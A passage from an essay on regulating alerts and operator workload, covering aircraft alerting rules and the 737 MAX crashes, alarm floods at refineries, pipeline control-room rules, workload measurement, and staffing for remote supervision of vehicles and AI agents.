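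The system can also combine messages. An engine shutdown may disable a generator, a hydraulic pump and an air supply, and one "engine shutdown" message can replace the whole set because they share a cause. Losing two hydraulic systems calls for a different procedure from losing one, so a single message for the double failure should replace the two separate ones. Otherwise the crew might work through the wrong checklist twice. Combining messages this way makes them more specific about what to do, whereas the plant that merges twenty alarms into "check the unit" to meet a numerical limit makes them less specific.

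Inhibiting an alert means preventing it from appearing at all. The circular recommends this when the alert could dangerously distract the crew, when they don't need the information, or when one higher-level alert can replace several. The system can inhibit alerts automatically, for instance during take-off, but crews may also need to do it themselves. For example, a crew who plan to land with an unusual flap setting can block the alert this would otherwise trigger, and the flight deck should show that the alert is blocked for as long as it is. The maker should show through analyses and tests that delaying or inhibiting alerts does not reduce safety.

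A forgotten inhibit on an aircraft lasts no longer than the flight, but one on a drilling rig or in a chemical plant could last for years. The Deepwater Horizon crew's gas alarm stayed inhibited for a year. A rule for such sites should also give each inhibit an expiry time, after which the alert comes back unless someone with authority renews the inhibit.

Under the circular, an alert should also lead the crew to the right checklist, which some aircraft display automatically. For a few very urgent warnings, such as "pull up", the crew act from training instead. Text messages should name the system, the location and the problem, as in "HYD L LOW" for low hydraulics on the left. Spoken messages should still make sense if the pilot misses a word. The circular advises against starting one with "don't", because a pilot who missed that word would hear the opposite instruction.

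### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the 737 MAX show how hard it is to meet the requirement "including conditions where multiple alerts are provided". A Lion Air flight crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes the alerts the crews received.

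Both accidents began with a wrong reading from one sensor that measures the angle of attack, the angle at which the aircraft meets the oncoming air. On the Lion Air flight the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right, and on the Ethiopian flight about 59 degrees higher. The aircraft had new software called MCAS, which took readings from a single sensor and pushed the nose down when the reading was too high. If the pilots corrected this with the trim switches, MCAS waited five seconds and pushed the nose down again. On the Lion Air flight this happened more than 20 times in about six minutes.

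The same faulty reading set off other signals:

| Signal | What it suggested |
| --- | --- |
| Stick shaker on the captain's side | The aircraft is about to stall |
| IAS DISAGREE | The two pilots' airspeed readings differ |
| ALT DISAGREE | The two pilots' altitude readings differ |
| Master Caution (Ethiopian flight) | Something needs attention |
| Heavier controls and a moving trim wheel | The stabiliser, the moving tailplane, is pushing the nose down |

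The remedy was the procedure for a runaway stabiliser, in which the pilots switch off the electric trim and adjust it by hand. None of the alerts named the stabiliser. The crews had to recognise the fault from the feel of the controls and the movement of the trim wheel, while the stick shaker falsely warned them of a stall. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a different crew faced the same failure, worked through checklists for unreliable airspeed, disagreeing altitudes and a runaway stabiliser, switched off the electric trim and finished the flight. Crews could survive the emergency, but only if they found the right one of several plausible checklists in time.

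Boeing had tested how pilots would respond if MCAS activated wrongly by moving the stabiliser directly in a simulator, so the test pilots felt the nose drop without the stick shaker or the disagreement alerts. Boeing assumed, as FAA guidance allowed, that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it at once, but in all three flights the pilots responded differently. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once would affect them. Its seven recommendations to the FAA included requiring manufacturers to consider every alert that might accompany a failure, and developing design standards for tools that show pilots which action to take first.

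These accidents are an imperfect test of 25.1322, because the MAX didn't have to meet all of it. The basic 737 design is older than the rule, and the FAA exempted the MAX from parts of it after Boeing argued that compliance would increase costs and training for an already safe aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *New Federal Law Mandates Safety System Upgrades For 737 MAX*. The alerts also contributed less to the accidents than poor MCAS software and Boeing's decision not to tell pilots about it.

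A modern alerting system might not have saved the crews either. The NTSB compared their situation with that of Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its airspeed probes became blocked. The A330 had a central display for failure messages, but French investigators concluded that the messages, which appeared one after another, did not let the crew quickly diagnose the blockage or connect it to the right procedure. Even if a rule requires a central display and ranked messages, the manufacturer still has to find out which alerts a single fault will trigger together and whether pilots can make sense of the combination.

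### What Congress required

In December 2020 Congress passed a law that reformed aircraft certification. One provision barred the FAA from certifying any new large aircraft type after 27 December 2022 unless its alerting system distinguished warnings, cautions and advisories, and helped the crew prioritise corrective actions and respond to system failures. Two versions of the MAX, the 737-7 and 737-10, were still awaiting certification when the deadline arrived.

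On 29 December 2022 Congress changed the provision to exempt any aircraft whose maker applied before 27 December 2020, according to the U.S. Code's *Title 49*. This covered both versions. In return, Congress required the whole MAX fleet to have an enhanced angle-of-attack system, which provides a third source of data to check against the two sensors, and a way for pilots to shut off stall and overspeed warnings. Boeing must pay for these changes because it holds the type certificate, according to the FAA's *Safety Enhancements to Flightcrew Alerting on Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft*.

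The deadlines run from the 737-10's certification on 20 October 2026 (Military Aerospace, *FAA certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10 as airlines prepare for deliveries*, 2026). Every MAX that receives its first airworthiness certificate from October 2027 onward must have both improvements, and US operators must update their existing aircraft by October 2029.

The shut-off switch meets a requirement that paragraph (d) of the rule already sets for new designs. Before the switch existed, EASA and Canada's regulator let crews silence a false stick shaker by pulling a circuit breaker. The FAA did not support this because it would distract pilots from flying. The new angle-of-attack system makes the false warning less likely. According to Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026), pilots will also no longer have to run through an extensive checklist when a sensor fails.

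These changes deal well with the fault that started both accidents. They help less with other faults that might set off a confusing mixture of alerts, because the aircraft still lacks a function, required by the 2020 law, that helps the crew decide what to do first. The amended alerting provision does not apply to the 737-10, although trade reports have described that aircraft as the first airliner certified under the law's full requirements.

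### When an alert reassures

Designers usually add alerts to prompt people to act, but alerts can also lead people to leave a system alone. Bogg and Birrell (2026), in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, found this in an experiment at Coventry University on remote supervision of automated vehicles. Twenty-four participants watched simulated fleets of three, five, seven and nine vehicles on a large screen, for 15 minutes per fleet size. Each vehicle was a video that stopped from time to time, for about 20 seconds on average. Participants had to decide whether a vehicle was stuck and, if so, hand it to another operator.

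The screen showed how long each vehicle had been stationary, a short message such as "Stopped In Congestion", and a coloured border. Green meant that the vehicle had not stopped, amber that it had stopped but probably only temporarily, and red that it might not be able to move again. The border normally turned amber after ten seconds. In the last event of each trial, the researchers kept a vehicle stationary for much longer and did not change the border's colour. In half of these events the vehicle needed help, and in the other half the delay was harmless.

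Without the amber border, participants intervened more often, both when a vehicle needed help (p = .004) and when it did not (p = .002), although Bogg and Birrell had expected them to miss more vehicles in trouble. Participants were more likely to intervene the longer a vehicle stood still (correlation of 0.83). Bogg and Birrell attribute this to a general urge to act, which the amber border reduced by showing that the vehicle had detected its situation.

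Part of the result may have a simpler explanation. If the border stayed green, it indicated a moving vehicle while the video and the timer showed a stationary one, so a participant who noticed the contradiction had good reason to suspect a fault. The design also can't separate the effect of the missing alert from the effects of fatigue or practice, because the altered event always came last. Each participant saw only four altered events, two of each kind.

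The wording of the message mattered more than the colour. When a vehicle asked for help, participants provided it 92% of the time, and when it didn't ask, they left it alone 94% of the time. Of the unnecessary interventions, 53.7% came while passengers were getting in or out, which took 45 seconds on average. Participants said they couldn't tell how far along the boarding or exiting was, and one described growing doubt about whether the stop was deliberate. Some suggested progress updates or a camera inside the vehicle. A message such as "Passenger boarding, usually takes under a minute" might have prevented many of those interventions.

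A vehicle should signal uncertainty with a message that has its own colour. Bogg and Birrell conclude instead that a vehicle should send a confirming message when all is well and no message when it is uncertain. A regulator should not adopt the second half of that advice. The amber border also reduced interventions that vehicles needed, so reassurance has a drawback. But a supervisor with nine vehicles might not notice that one message is missing, and a broken connection also stops messages.

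### Takeover requests in cars

Car drivers get no checklist and little training, so their alerts have to be simpler than a pilot's. The AAA Foundation's *Human-Machine Interfaces and Vehicle Automation* (2022) narrowed 13,899 articles down to 96 relevant studies and drew ten recommendations from them and from existing guidelines. On the form of the alert, it recommends that:

- systems use more than one sense
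- displays show continuous status with standard symbols, and use text mainly to explain unfamiliar symbols when time isn't short
- sound or touch redirect the driver's attention in critical situations

The system should always show clearly whether it is on, and should support the driver's decision while guarding against accidental activation or deactivation. An alert should appear close to the driver's line of sight, point to the source of danger, and give the reason for the takeover request. It should come early enough for the driver to regain control safely. It should also match the urgency of the situation, come in stages, and grow more intense as time runs out.

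Much of this agrees with the aircraft rule. The main difference is the preference for symbols, which suit drivers who have a few seconds and no manual. The recommendation to give the reason for an alert matters most for the phone users in the British study, who took the wheel quickly but may not have known what to do. A roadworks symbol would at least have given them something to look for.

The foundation's example of a staged alert starts with a visual signal and adds sound later, which works for a driver who is watching the road but wastes time for one who is reading. UN Regulation 157 avoids this delay by requiring sound or vibration from the start of a takeover request. Most of the studies the foundation reviewed took place in simulators or laboratories, and all were published before May 2021, so they can't show how owners respond after years with the same car.

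### Rewriting a poor alert

Supervisors of AI agents have no equivalent of the aircraft rule, and many agents still send messages written for programmers. Suppose an agent is moving a company's customer records to a new database and stops halfway. At 4.50 pm the person responsible receives this:

> Migration task: integrity exception 0x3F. Agent awaiting input. Continue? Yes / No

The message doesn't describe the problem or give any deadline. "Yes" might mean that the agent should carry on with the damaged records, and "No" might leave both databases incomplete. A busy person will probably press "Yes" because it sounds like the normal course. A better alert would read:

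| Part | Text |
| --- | --- |
| Condition | The move of customer records has stopped. 41,000 of 60,000 records are in the new database. 212 do not match any account. |
| Urgency | CAUTION: no data lost so far. Please read this now. |
| Time left | Choose by 5.30 pm (40 minutes). The website switches to the new database at 6 pm. |
| Suggested action | Restore the old database, which takes 25 minutes. Or: continue the move and set the 212 records aside for review. |
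| If nobody acts | At 5.30 pm the agent will restore the old database and cancel the switch. |

Restoring the database takes 25 minutes and must finish by 6 pm, so it must start by 5.35. The alert sets the deadline at 5.30 to leave five minutes to spare. A 6 pm deadline would have been a serious mistake, because a person who answered at 5.55 would have been too late. The alert gives a clock time as well as a countdown because the person may read it long after it arrived.

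Buttons should carry the name of the action, such as "Restore old database", never just "Yes". The alert should also separate what the system has measured from what it has guessed. For example, "212 records do not match any account" is a count that the person can verify by opening the list, while "The accounts were probably deleted last year" is a guess and should be labelled as one. A suggested action encourages automation bias because accepting it is the easiest choice, so for decisions that people can't easily undo, the alert should link to the evidence and offer at least one real alternative.

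The same alert also needs an ending. If a colleague fixes the records at 5.10 pm, the system should withdraw the request and say that it has done so, or the person may restore the old database for no reason. A clause that covers these points could read:

Each alert that asks for a decision must state the condition, its urgency, the response deadline, the suggested action and what the system will do if nobody responds. The system must mark any cause it has inferred rather than measured. It must withdraw the alert when the condition ends and tell the operator that it has done so.

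A provider could satisfy this clause with long, unreadable messages. The first line should therefore state the condition and the deadline, and the provider should have to show that operators can find both quickly. A very urgent alert, such as one that gives an operator five seconds to stop a machine, should begin with a single instruction and leave the explanation for afterward.

### Do detailed rules age badly?

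Critics of detailed rules have a good example in 25.1322. The previous version, which took effect in February 1977, prescribed coloured lights. Aircraft makers moved on to screens, voices and vibration, but the FAA did not amend the rule for almost 34 years. In the meantime, makers had to do extra work to show compliance, and the FAA had to write special conditions for designs that the rule did not cover.

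The 2011 version goes out of date more slowly because it mostly describes what alerts must do. It requires alerts to use two senses but doesn't specify a bell or a lamp. Boeing pointed out during the consultation that a reference to "multi-color displays" would have excluded ordinary warning lights, and the FAA removed it. The circular gives finer details, such as a pitch range for sounds (200 to 4,500 hertz), a minimum letter height and a limit of about ten distinct tones. The FAA can revise these without rewriting the rule.

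Even so, general wording needs interpretation. Airbus raised the question of red failure flags in its comments on the proposed rule, and the final rule did not settle it. A later paper published by the FAA recommended that aviation authorities adopt a common policy on these flags, partly because manufacturers and regulators were interpreting the same rule differently.

Common conventions help people who change systems. A pilot who moves to another aircraft does not have to relearn in an emergency that red means "act now". But the same argument can also block improvement. A new alerting system on some MAX models would have split the 737 family in two, and The Air Current reported that pilots would probably not have switched between the two groups. Broderick and Goldstein reported in *U.S. Pilots Split Over Boeing 737 MAX Crew Alerting Need* that US pilot groups disagreed about which course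 was safer, because small differences between nearly identical aircraft can confuse crews. As a result, Boeing can still build aircraft with an alerting system that dates from 1967.

That concern is reasonable for any single change, but it applies equally to the next one, so an exemption based on it may never end. AviationPros' *As Boeing Pushes for Exemption for MAX 10* reports that the FAA asked MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, to assess two ways of limiting such exemptions. One would set a number of years after which any new model based on an old design needs completely new certification. The other would require formal public documentation of each exception. A regulator could adopt both, and publication is easy enough to require from the start.

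Cost is a fairly weak objection to alerting rules for new designs. The FAA estimated that the 2011 rule would add about $0.7 million to the certification of each new aircraft type, or $7.7 million in total over 20 years, and would bring $8.3 million in benefits by preventing at least ten serious injuries. The estimated benefits only slightly exceed the costs, but the costs are small. Changing an existing fleet costs far more, which is a reason to settle conventions early.

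Alerts from AI agents should be standardised now, because someone may supervise agents from three companies in one afternoon, and a red banner may mean "danger" in one, "task failed" in another and "subscription expired" in the third. The rule should set only the few things that people learn on one system and expect on the next, such as the three alert levels, their colours and the order of information in an alert. Sizes, sounds and layouts belong in guidance that the regulator must review every few years, and a provider who can show that a different design works as well should be free to use it.

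## Limiting the operator's workload

An operator may not respond to a clear and accurate alert because they are busy or tired. At Milford Haven, operators had hundreds of alarms to deal with, but even a single alarm can go unanswered when the operator is on the phone, greeting a visitor or nearing the end of a double shift. Workload rules must therefore cover everything an operator does and how long they have been at work, as well as the number of alarms.

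### The US pipeline rule

The United States already has such a rule for controllers who run oil and gas pipelines from control rooms. The NTSB had investigated several accidents in which controllers were slow to respond after their software showed signs of a leak. Its 2005 study of the problem shaped the rule, which the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA) published in the Federal Register (2009).

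*Control room management* (49 CFR 195.446), the US rule for liquid pipelines, requires each pipeline company to have a written alarm management plan. Gas pipelines have a matching rule. Both rules call the company the "operator" and the person at the screen the "controller". Under the plan, the company must monitor the content and volume of the activity required of each controller, so that controllers have enough time to analyse alarms and react to them. It must do this at least once every calendar year, at intervals of no more than 15 months, and correct any problems it finds.

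The duty to limit workload covers more than alarms. PHMSA's guidance, *Control Room Management Frequently Asked Questions* (2018), also counts phone calls, shift handovers, visitors, paperwork, weather reports, security cameras and conversations with managers. A controller who receives only three alarms an hour may still miss one during a long call, and the alarm log alone would not show why.

Other parts of the rule remove some of the causes of overload. Every month the company must list the safety alarms that were inhibited for longer than maintenance required and those that gave false alerts. Every year it must check that safety alarms have the right thresholds and descriptions. It must involve control room staff when it plans changes to the pipeline, and after a reportable accident it must examine whether controller fatigue contributed.

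PHMSA sets no uniform benchmark for controllers' workload, no maximum number of alarms per shift and no standard time for responding to an alarm, because pipelines and consoles differ. Each company has to choose its own criteria, document them and evaluate them every year. But a company can't justify a workload only by pointing out that it has not changed for years, even if nothing has gone wrong.

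This is a management plan, with the usual weakness that the company sets its own test. A company could count a controller's tasks over a quiet week, find that they take 20 minutes an hour, and record that the controller has plenty of time. The same controller might have 55 minutes of work in the hour when the shift changes and several customers call at once. An inspector should ask for the figures for the busiest hour. PHMSA doesn't require a formal time study, but it expects companies to keep enough evidence to support their conclusions.

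### Limits on hours

The pipeline rule also requires each company to set a maximum number of working hours, and shifts that leave enough time off for eight hours of continuous sleep. Companies may exceed the maximum in an emergency if safe operation requires it. The rule gives no maximum of its own, but PHMSA's guidance suggests these limits for controllers who work outside ordinary daytime hours:

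| Limit | PHMSA's suggestion |
| --- | --- |
| Duty in any 7 days | 65 hours |
| Duty in any 24 hours | 14 hours, including handover |
| Rest after reaching the weekly limit or working seven shifts in a row | At least 35 hours |
| Rest between shifts | Enough for eight hours of sleep, and preferably ten hours off |

Meetings, drills and training count as duty. Five 12-hour shifts, each with a half-hour handover at each end, come to 65 hours.

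The guidance isn't binding, but a company that exceeds these limits must be able to show why its schedule doesn't increase the risk of fatigue. A drafter could copy this arrangement, which gives inspectors a number to start from and leaves room for unusual sites. One exception looks too generous, because it lets controllers on 12-hour shifts occasionally work 18 hours, or 19 with handover, if they stay within the weekly limit. Few people would cope well with an alarm flood in their nineteenth hour, so a stricter rule could require a second qualified person in the room.

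Limits on hours also determine the minimum number of operators. A desk staffed day and night needs 168 hours of cover a week. Two people can't provide that within a 65-hour weekly limit, and three would have little spare time to cover illness, leave or training.

Limits on working hours do not control how hard people work during those hours. PHMSA describes an extreme case in which a controller is on the last day of a run of shifts, close to the maximum hours, at the busiest desk, between 4 and 6 in the morning. Each of these conditions might be acceptable alone, but a company that checks hours and workload separately could approve the combination without noticing it.

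### How many alarms are too many

Companies that want a number for alarms usually take it from one of two documents, and PHMSA encourages them to consult both. ISA-18.2, or ISA's *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016), is an American standard from the International Society of Automation. EEMUA 191 is a guide from an association of companies that own and run industrial plants, and its latest edition is EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024). IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) draws on both documents, and on the international counterpart of the ISA standard, for these benchmarks for each operator's console:

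| Measure | Target | Poor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average alarms in ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in alarm flood | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |

One alarm every ten minutes is 144 a day. The IChemE Safety Centre reasons that an operator needs about ten minutes to evaluate an alarm, correct the problem and see the process recover. By that estimate, an operator at the target rate would spend the whole shift on alarms. The operator can do other things while waiting for the process to recover, but the target still makes more sense as a maximum than as a comfortable load. The centre also cautions that the benchmarks suit large plants with central control rooms, and that other industries need to adjust them.

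Many plants have been nowhere near the target. Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) compares it with averages from several industries:

| | Alarms per day | Peak alarms in ten minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recommended | 144 | 10 |
| Oil and gas | 1,200 | 220 |
| Petrochemicals | 1,500 | 180 |
| Power | 2,000 | 350 |
| Other | 900 | 180 |

These figures are old and not fully consistent. The same table gives power plants an average of eight alarms in ten minutes, which would make 1,152 a day, not 2,000. Even the lower figure is eight times the recommendation. Five years later, the Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016) noted that meeting EEMUA 191 could still mean cutting alarms by a factor of ten.

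A few badly configured alarms often cause much of an operator's alarm load. At one petrochemical plant in the Energy Institute's 2011 briefing, nine alarms produced 85% of all alarm activity, and one of them went off 921 times in a week. Repairing or removing the worst alarms takes little work compared with reviewing every alarm on the site, so a regulator can reasonably expect it within weeks.

### Why a monthly average is not enough

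A refinery can meet its monthly alarm targets and still overwhelm its operators during an emergency. On 20 September 2022, a series of upsets at BP's refinery near Toledo, Ohio, sent liquid naphtha into a drum meant for fuel gas. Workers released naphtha to the ground, the vapour ignited, and two of them died. The CSB, the US board that investigates chemical accidents, counted 3,712 alarms in the 12 hours before the fire, or about one every 12 seconds, at a console normally staffed by one operator.

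The drum's high-level alarm sounded at 6.10 pm. The refinery counted that alarm and the operator's response to it as a safeguard, and the system had correctly marked it as high priority. But 55 alarms arrived in the seven minutes from 6.10, and an operator did not radio the workers outside until 6.17, after a second, more serious alarm. An operator had also temporarily hidden the two high-level alarms for another vessel as it filled with naphtha, which took them off the list of active alarms. The CSB concluded that the flood of alarms delayed responses to critical alarms and contributed to the accident.

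The console had met the ISA targets in most months of 2022. It was in an alarm flood for 0.18% of January, 0.30% of February and 0.69% of the day before the fire, but for 68.75% of the day of the fire. The 1% target in ISA-18.2 covers at least 30 days of data, and the CSB points out that 1% of a month is about 7.2 hours. An operator could therefore spend almost a whole eight-hour shift in an alarm flood while the site met the target.

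Better limits exist for single events. According to the CSB, EEMUA's guidance for the period after a major upset describes 20 to 100 alarms in ten minutes as "hard to cope with" and more than 100 as excessive. The ASM Consortium, another industry group, recommends an investigation whenever the peak passes 50. The Toledo console was above 50 for four hours that day. In 2024 the CSB asked ISA to add targets for the number, length, size and peak rate of individual floods, and ISA intends to do so, according to CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2025). The refinery now analyses floods daily as well as monthly, and follows up whenever a console passes a set number of alarms in ten minutes, according to CSB's *Status Change Summary*.

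Software can prevent some of the alarms in a flood. When a unit shuts down, the system can suppress alarms that matter only while the unit is running, and a short delay stops an alarm from repeating when a reading hovers around its threshold. The Toledo refinery already used some of these techniques, but during the last 75 minutes, six alarms still accounted for nearly half of the 765 activations, and one went off 22 times in a minute.

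If an alarm flood continues anyway, the remaining way to reduce the workload is to give the operator less to control. The CSB concluded that shutting down the crude unit, or circulating oil through it without new feed, would probably have let the operators cope. Managers had discussed both options that afternoon but decided to keep the unit running, much as staff at Milford Haven had kept the cracker going. A rule could require each site to decide in advance how long a flood may last before the operator must move the plant to a safer state. The operator would then not have to argue for a shutdown while alarms were still arriving.

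A rule that uses one of these numbers should also cite the edition it comes from. Otherwise, a private committee can change a legal limit without the regulator's agreement by revising its standard. The 144 figure comes from earlier editions of EEMUA 191, so a drafter should check it against the fourth edition, published in November 2024, which covers workload in steady and abnormal operation under separate headings. IEC (2022) is the second edition of the international standard, IEC 62682, and ISA began work on a third edition of its own standard the same year.

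### Measuring workload

An alarm rate is only a rough guide to workload, because one alarm may take ten seconds to handle and another an hour. Engineers usually measure workload in one of three ways.

The simplest way to estimate workload is to add up task times and divide by the time available. Suppose in an hour a controller handles six alarms at three minutes each, five calls at two minutes each, eight minutes of log entries and six minutes of planned valve changes. That makes 42 minutes of work, or 70% of the hour. An inspector can check this figure against recordings. But the calculation treats the work as evenly spread. If two of the alarms and two of the calls arrive in the same ten minutes, they take up all of that time, and a third alarm has to wait. The method also leaves out thinking and watching, which nobody can time with a stopwatch.

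A company can instead measure performance, such as how long operators take to answer alarms and how many they miss. These measures come closest to what the regulator cares about, and control systems already record much of the data. But people under pressure try harder or drop less visible tasks, so their performance may look normal until it suddenly collapses. Averages can also hide a decline, as they would have on the children's hospital ward, where mainly the slowest responses got worse. Some researchers add a small extra task, such as pressing a button when a light comes on, because operators neglect it before they neglect their real work. This is useful in a simulator but distracts operators in a live control room.

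The third way is to ask the operators. The best-known questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX. After a task, operators rate their mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and own performance from 0 to 100. They then compare the six scales in pairs and choose the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. A scale's weight is the number of times they chose it. The overall score is the sum of each rating multiplied by its weight, divided by 15, the number of pairs.

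| Scale | Rating | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mental demand | 80 | 4 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 |
| Time pressure | 90 | 5 |
| Performance (high means poor) | 40 | 2 |
| Effort | 70 | 3 |
| Frustration | 50 | 1 |

This operator's weighted score is 1,110 / 15, or 74. Many researchers skip the weights and take the plain average, which here is 57. A rule that capped the score at 60 would reject the weighted score but accept the plain average, though both come from the same answers.

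The NASA-TLX workload questionnaire is poorly suited to setting a legal limit, because no score marks the point at which work becomes unsafe and people use the rating scales differently. Operators also answer from memory after the busy period, and they may worry about what their employer will do with the answers. The questionnaire works better for comparisons, such as when the same controllers rate an old and a new display.

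A rule could require task times for the busiest hour and response times from the log, including the slowest 5%. Operators' confidential ratings can then show whether they are coping only by working unusually hard. If the three measures conflict, the company should have to find out why before it adds any duties.

### One person, many systems

Workload becomes harder to judge when one person supervises many vehicles, robots or AI agents, because each system needs attention at its own time. The usual starting point is a formula called fan-out, which predicts how many systems one person can handle:

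fan-out = NT / IT + 1

Neglect time (NT) is how long a system can run before it needs attention, and interaction time (IT) is how long a person takes to deal with it. If an AI agent works for 12 minutes and then needs three minutes of review, one person can supervise NT / IT + 1 = 12 / 3 + 1 = 5 agents. With five agents, the reviews fill the whole 15-minute cycle.

That result assumes that the agents take turns perfectly and that the person switches between them instantly. *Show Me What's Wrong* (Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues, 2024) describes how Cummings and colleagues corrected the formula by adding waiting time. An agent may wait because the person is busy with another agent or needs time to work out what is happening. If waiting adds three minutes to each review, the same person can supervise only 12 / (3 + 3) + 1 = 3 agents. For drones and other unmanned vehicles, the correction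 reduced the predicted capacity by 36% to 67%.

Even the corrected formula gives only the point at which the person has no time left, and delays become serious well before then. Suppose a driverless vehicle asks a remote operator for help once an hour on average, and each request takes two minutes. The simple formula allows 60 / 2 + 1 = 31 vehicles. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives the average wait before the operator starts on a request:

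average wait = λ / (μ (μ − λ))

Here λ is the number of requests that arrive per hour, and μ is the number the operator can handle per hour, which is 30. The formula assumes that requests arrive at random and that handling times vary widely, following an exponential distribution with a mean of two minutes. With 20 vehicles, the average wait is 20 / (30 × 10) hours, or four minutes.

| Vehicles for one operator | Share of time busy | Average wait |
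| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 33% | 1 minute |
| 15 | 50% | 2 minutes |
| 20 | 67% | 4 minutes |
| 25 | 83% | 10 minutes |
| 29 | 97% | 58 minutes |

Going from 10 vehicles to 20 adds three minutes to the wait, but going from 25 to 29 adds 48 minutes. The wait stays down to four minutes because the operator is idle for a third of the shift, though a manager may see that idle time as a waste of money.

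If five operators share 100 vehicles and each request goes to whoever is free, the average wait falls to about 24 seconds. The ratio is still 20 vehicles per operator, and each operator is still busy 67% of the time.

| | One operator, 20 vehicles | Five operators, 100 vehicles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average wait | 4 minutes | 24 seconds |
| Requests that wait more than 1 minute | 56% | 14% |
| Requests that wait more than 10 minutes | 13% | About 1 in 13,000 |

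Sharing works because the five operators are rarely all busy at once. The model slightly overestimates both waits because a vehicle waiting for help makes no new requests. Correcting for this lowers the averages to about 2.5 minutes and 17 seconds, so most of the gap remains.

A ratio alone therefore doesn't ensure a timely response. Lowering the limit from 20 vehicles per operator to ten would still allow a company with one operator and ten vehicles, where the average wait is a minute, but would rule out the company with five operators and 100 vehicles, where the average wait is 24 seconds.

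Sharing vehicles among several operators doesn't shorten waits when every vehicle needs help at the same time. If a power cut disables the traffic lights and all 100 vehicles ask for help at once, the five operators need 40 minutes to answer them, and the average vehicle waits 19 minutes. One operator with 20 vehicles would take just as long. For such events, the company needs reserve staff or a fallback that leaves the vehicles somewhere safe.

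### Rules for remote supervision

Regulators have mostly avoided staffing ratios for driverless cars, and China is the main exception. According to Human Progress, Chinese regulators long required about one remote safety operator for every three vehicles, out of concern for road safety and taxi drivers' jobs, but have since loosened the requirement. For drones, the FAA's Part 107 rule has long barred a pilot from flying more than one small drone at a time without a waiver.

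European rules concentrate on what remote staff must be able to do:

- Switzerland requires companies to monitor driverless vehicles and be able to support them or, in exceptional cases, drive them remotely, as the Swiss Association for Autonomous Mobility explains.
- France distinguishes the operator who intervenes from a supervisor who checks that the operator follows the procedures, and requires authorisation for remote operators, according to the transport ministry's DGITM (2024).
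- Germany requires "technical supervision", a person whom the car can contact by radio in exceptional situations, as Heise's *Federal government creates legal basis for the use of remote-controlled cars* describes.

Germany also has a separate regulation for remotely driven cars, in force since December 2025. Bird & Bird's *Germany* notes that it places most duties, including training and operation, on the vehicle's keeper, although many who commented on the draft wanted the company that runs the remote control technology to be responsible for operating the system. The duty to limit operators' workload should fall on whoever decides how many people are on shift.

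According to a 2026 proposal on GlobalAutoRegs, the UN's draft rules on automated driving refer to remote functions 19 times but define only remote termination. The proposal recommends separate definitions of remote monitoring, assistance and intervention. Any ratio of vehicles to operators would depend on these definitions, because a person who watches vehicles continuously can handle far fewer than one who only answers requests.

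An operator can cover more vehicles by answering their requests for advice than by monitoring them. *How many autonomous vehicles can one person monitor?* (Moran, 2025) reports that one person can safely monitor up to five self-driving vehicles, according to researchers at Coventry University. Stewart Birrell of the university says in Highways News' *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* that five is enough to keep operations efficient without overwhelming the operator. Waymo's robotaxis drive themselves and ask for advice when they need it. In February 2026 the company had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026).

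Nobody outside Waymo can tell from that ratio whether 70 agents are enough, because the rate of requests is secret. If each request took two minutes, 70 agents could handle 2,100 an hour. If each of the 3,000 vehicles asked once every two hours, the agents would be busy 71% of the time and vehicles would hardly ever wait. If each asked once an hour, the backlog would grow by 900 requests an hour. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, says that he asked seven companies, including Waymo, Tesla and Zoox, how often remote staff help their vehicles, and all seven refused to answer. Markey is a critic of the industry, but since every company refused, the most likely reason is that they don't want to be compared.

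The same investigation found no US federal standards for remote assistance, and it closely examined signal delays, which averaged between 80 and 300 milliseconds one way. These delays matter when a person is steering, as Tesla's remote staff may do at up to 10 mph. For a stopped vehicle that needs advice, a third of a second is trivial compared with a four-minute queue, so a rule on remote assistance should regulate the total wait. California's April 2026 rules set licensing, permit and training standards for remote drivers and assistants, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. They also require companies to report immobilised vehicles and let the state restrict fleet size. The state could use these powers to shrink a fleet whose vehicles wait too long, which would address the problem more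 directly than a ratio.

A clause for remote supervision could read:

For each kind of request, the deployer must set the longest safe wait and show that operators answer at least 99% of requests within it, including in the busiest hour of the month. The deployer must report the number of operators on duty, the number of requests, and the handling and waiting times. It must also state how many systems could need help at once and what each will do while it waits.

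Requiring companies to answer 99% of requests within the time limit during the busiest hour stops them from hiding long waits in a monthly average. With five operators for 100 vehicles, about 1.2% of requests would wait longer than a four-minute limit, so the company would narrowly fail and need a sixth operator at busy times.

A company could also meet the clause by rushing its operators, or by programming vehicles to ask for help less often. Wrong answers can be as dangerous as late ones. The Markey report describes a Waymo car that passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information, although nothing suggests the assistant was rushed. The regulator should therefore check a sample of answers for accuracy and look for vehicles that should have asked for help but did not.

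## Training operators and keeping them attentive

An operator with enough time and a reasonable workload may still not know what an alert means, or may have stopped paying attention before it came. Training can help a lot with the first problem but much less with the second, because even skilled operators lose concentration when nothing happens for hours.

### What a training rule can demand

The US pipeline rule, which also covers workload and hours, has a paragraph on training. Under this part of the Code of Federal Regulations, each company must train its controllers for the roles it has given them and review the content of the programme every year. The programme must include:

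- abnormal conditions that are likely to occur together or one after another
- practice at recognising abnormal conditions, either on a simulator or in a tabletop exercise, in which staff talk through a scenario
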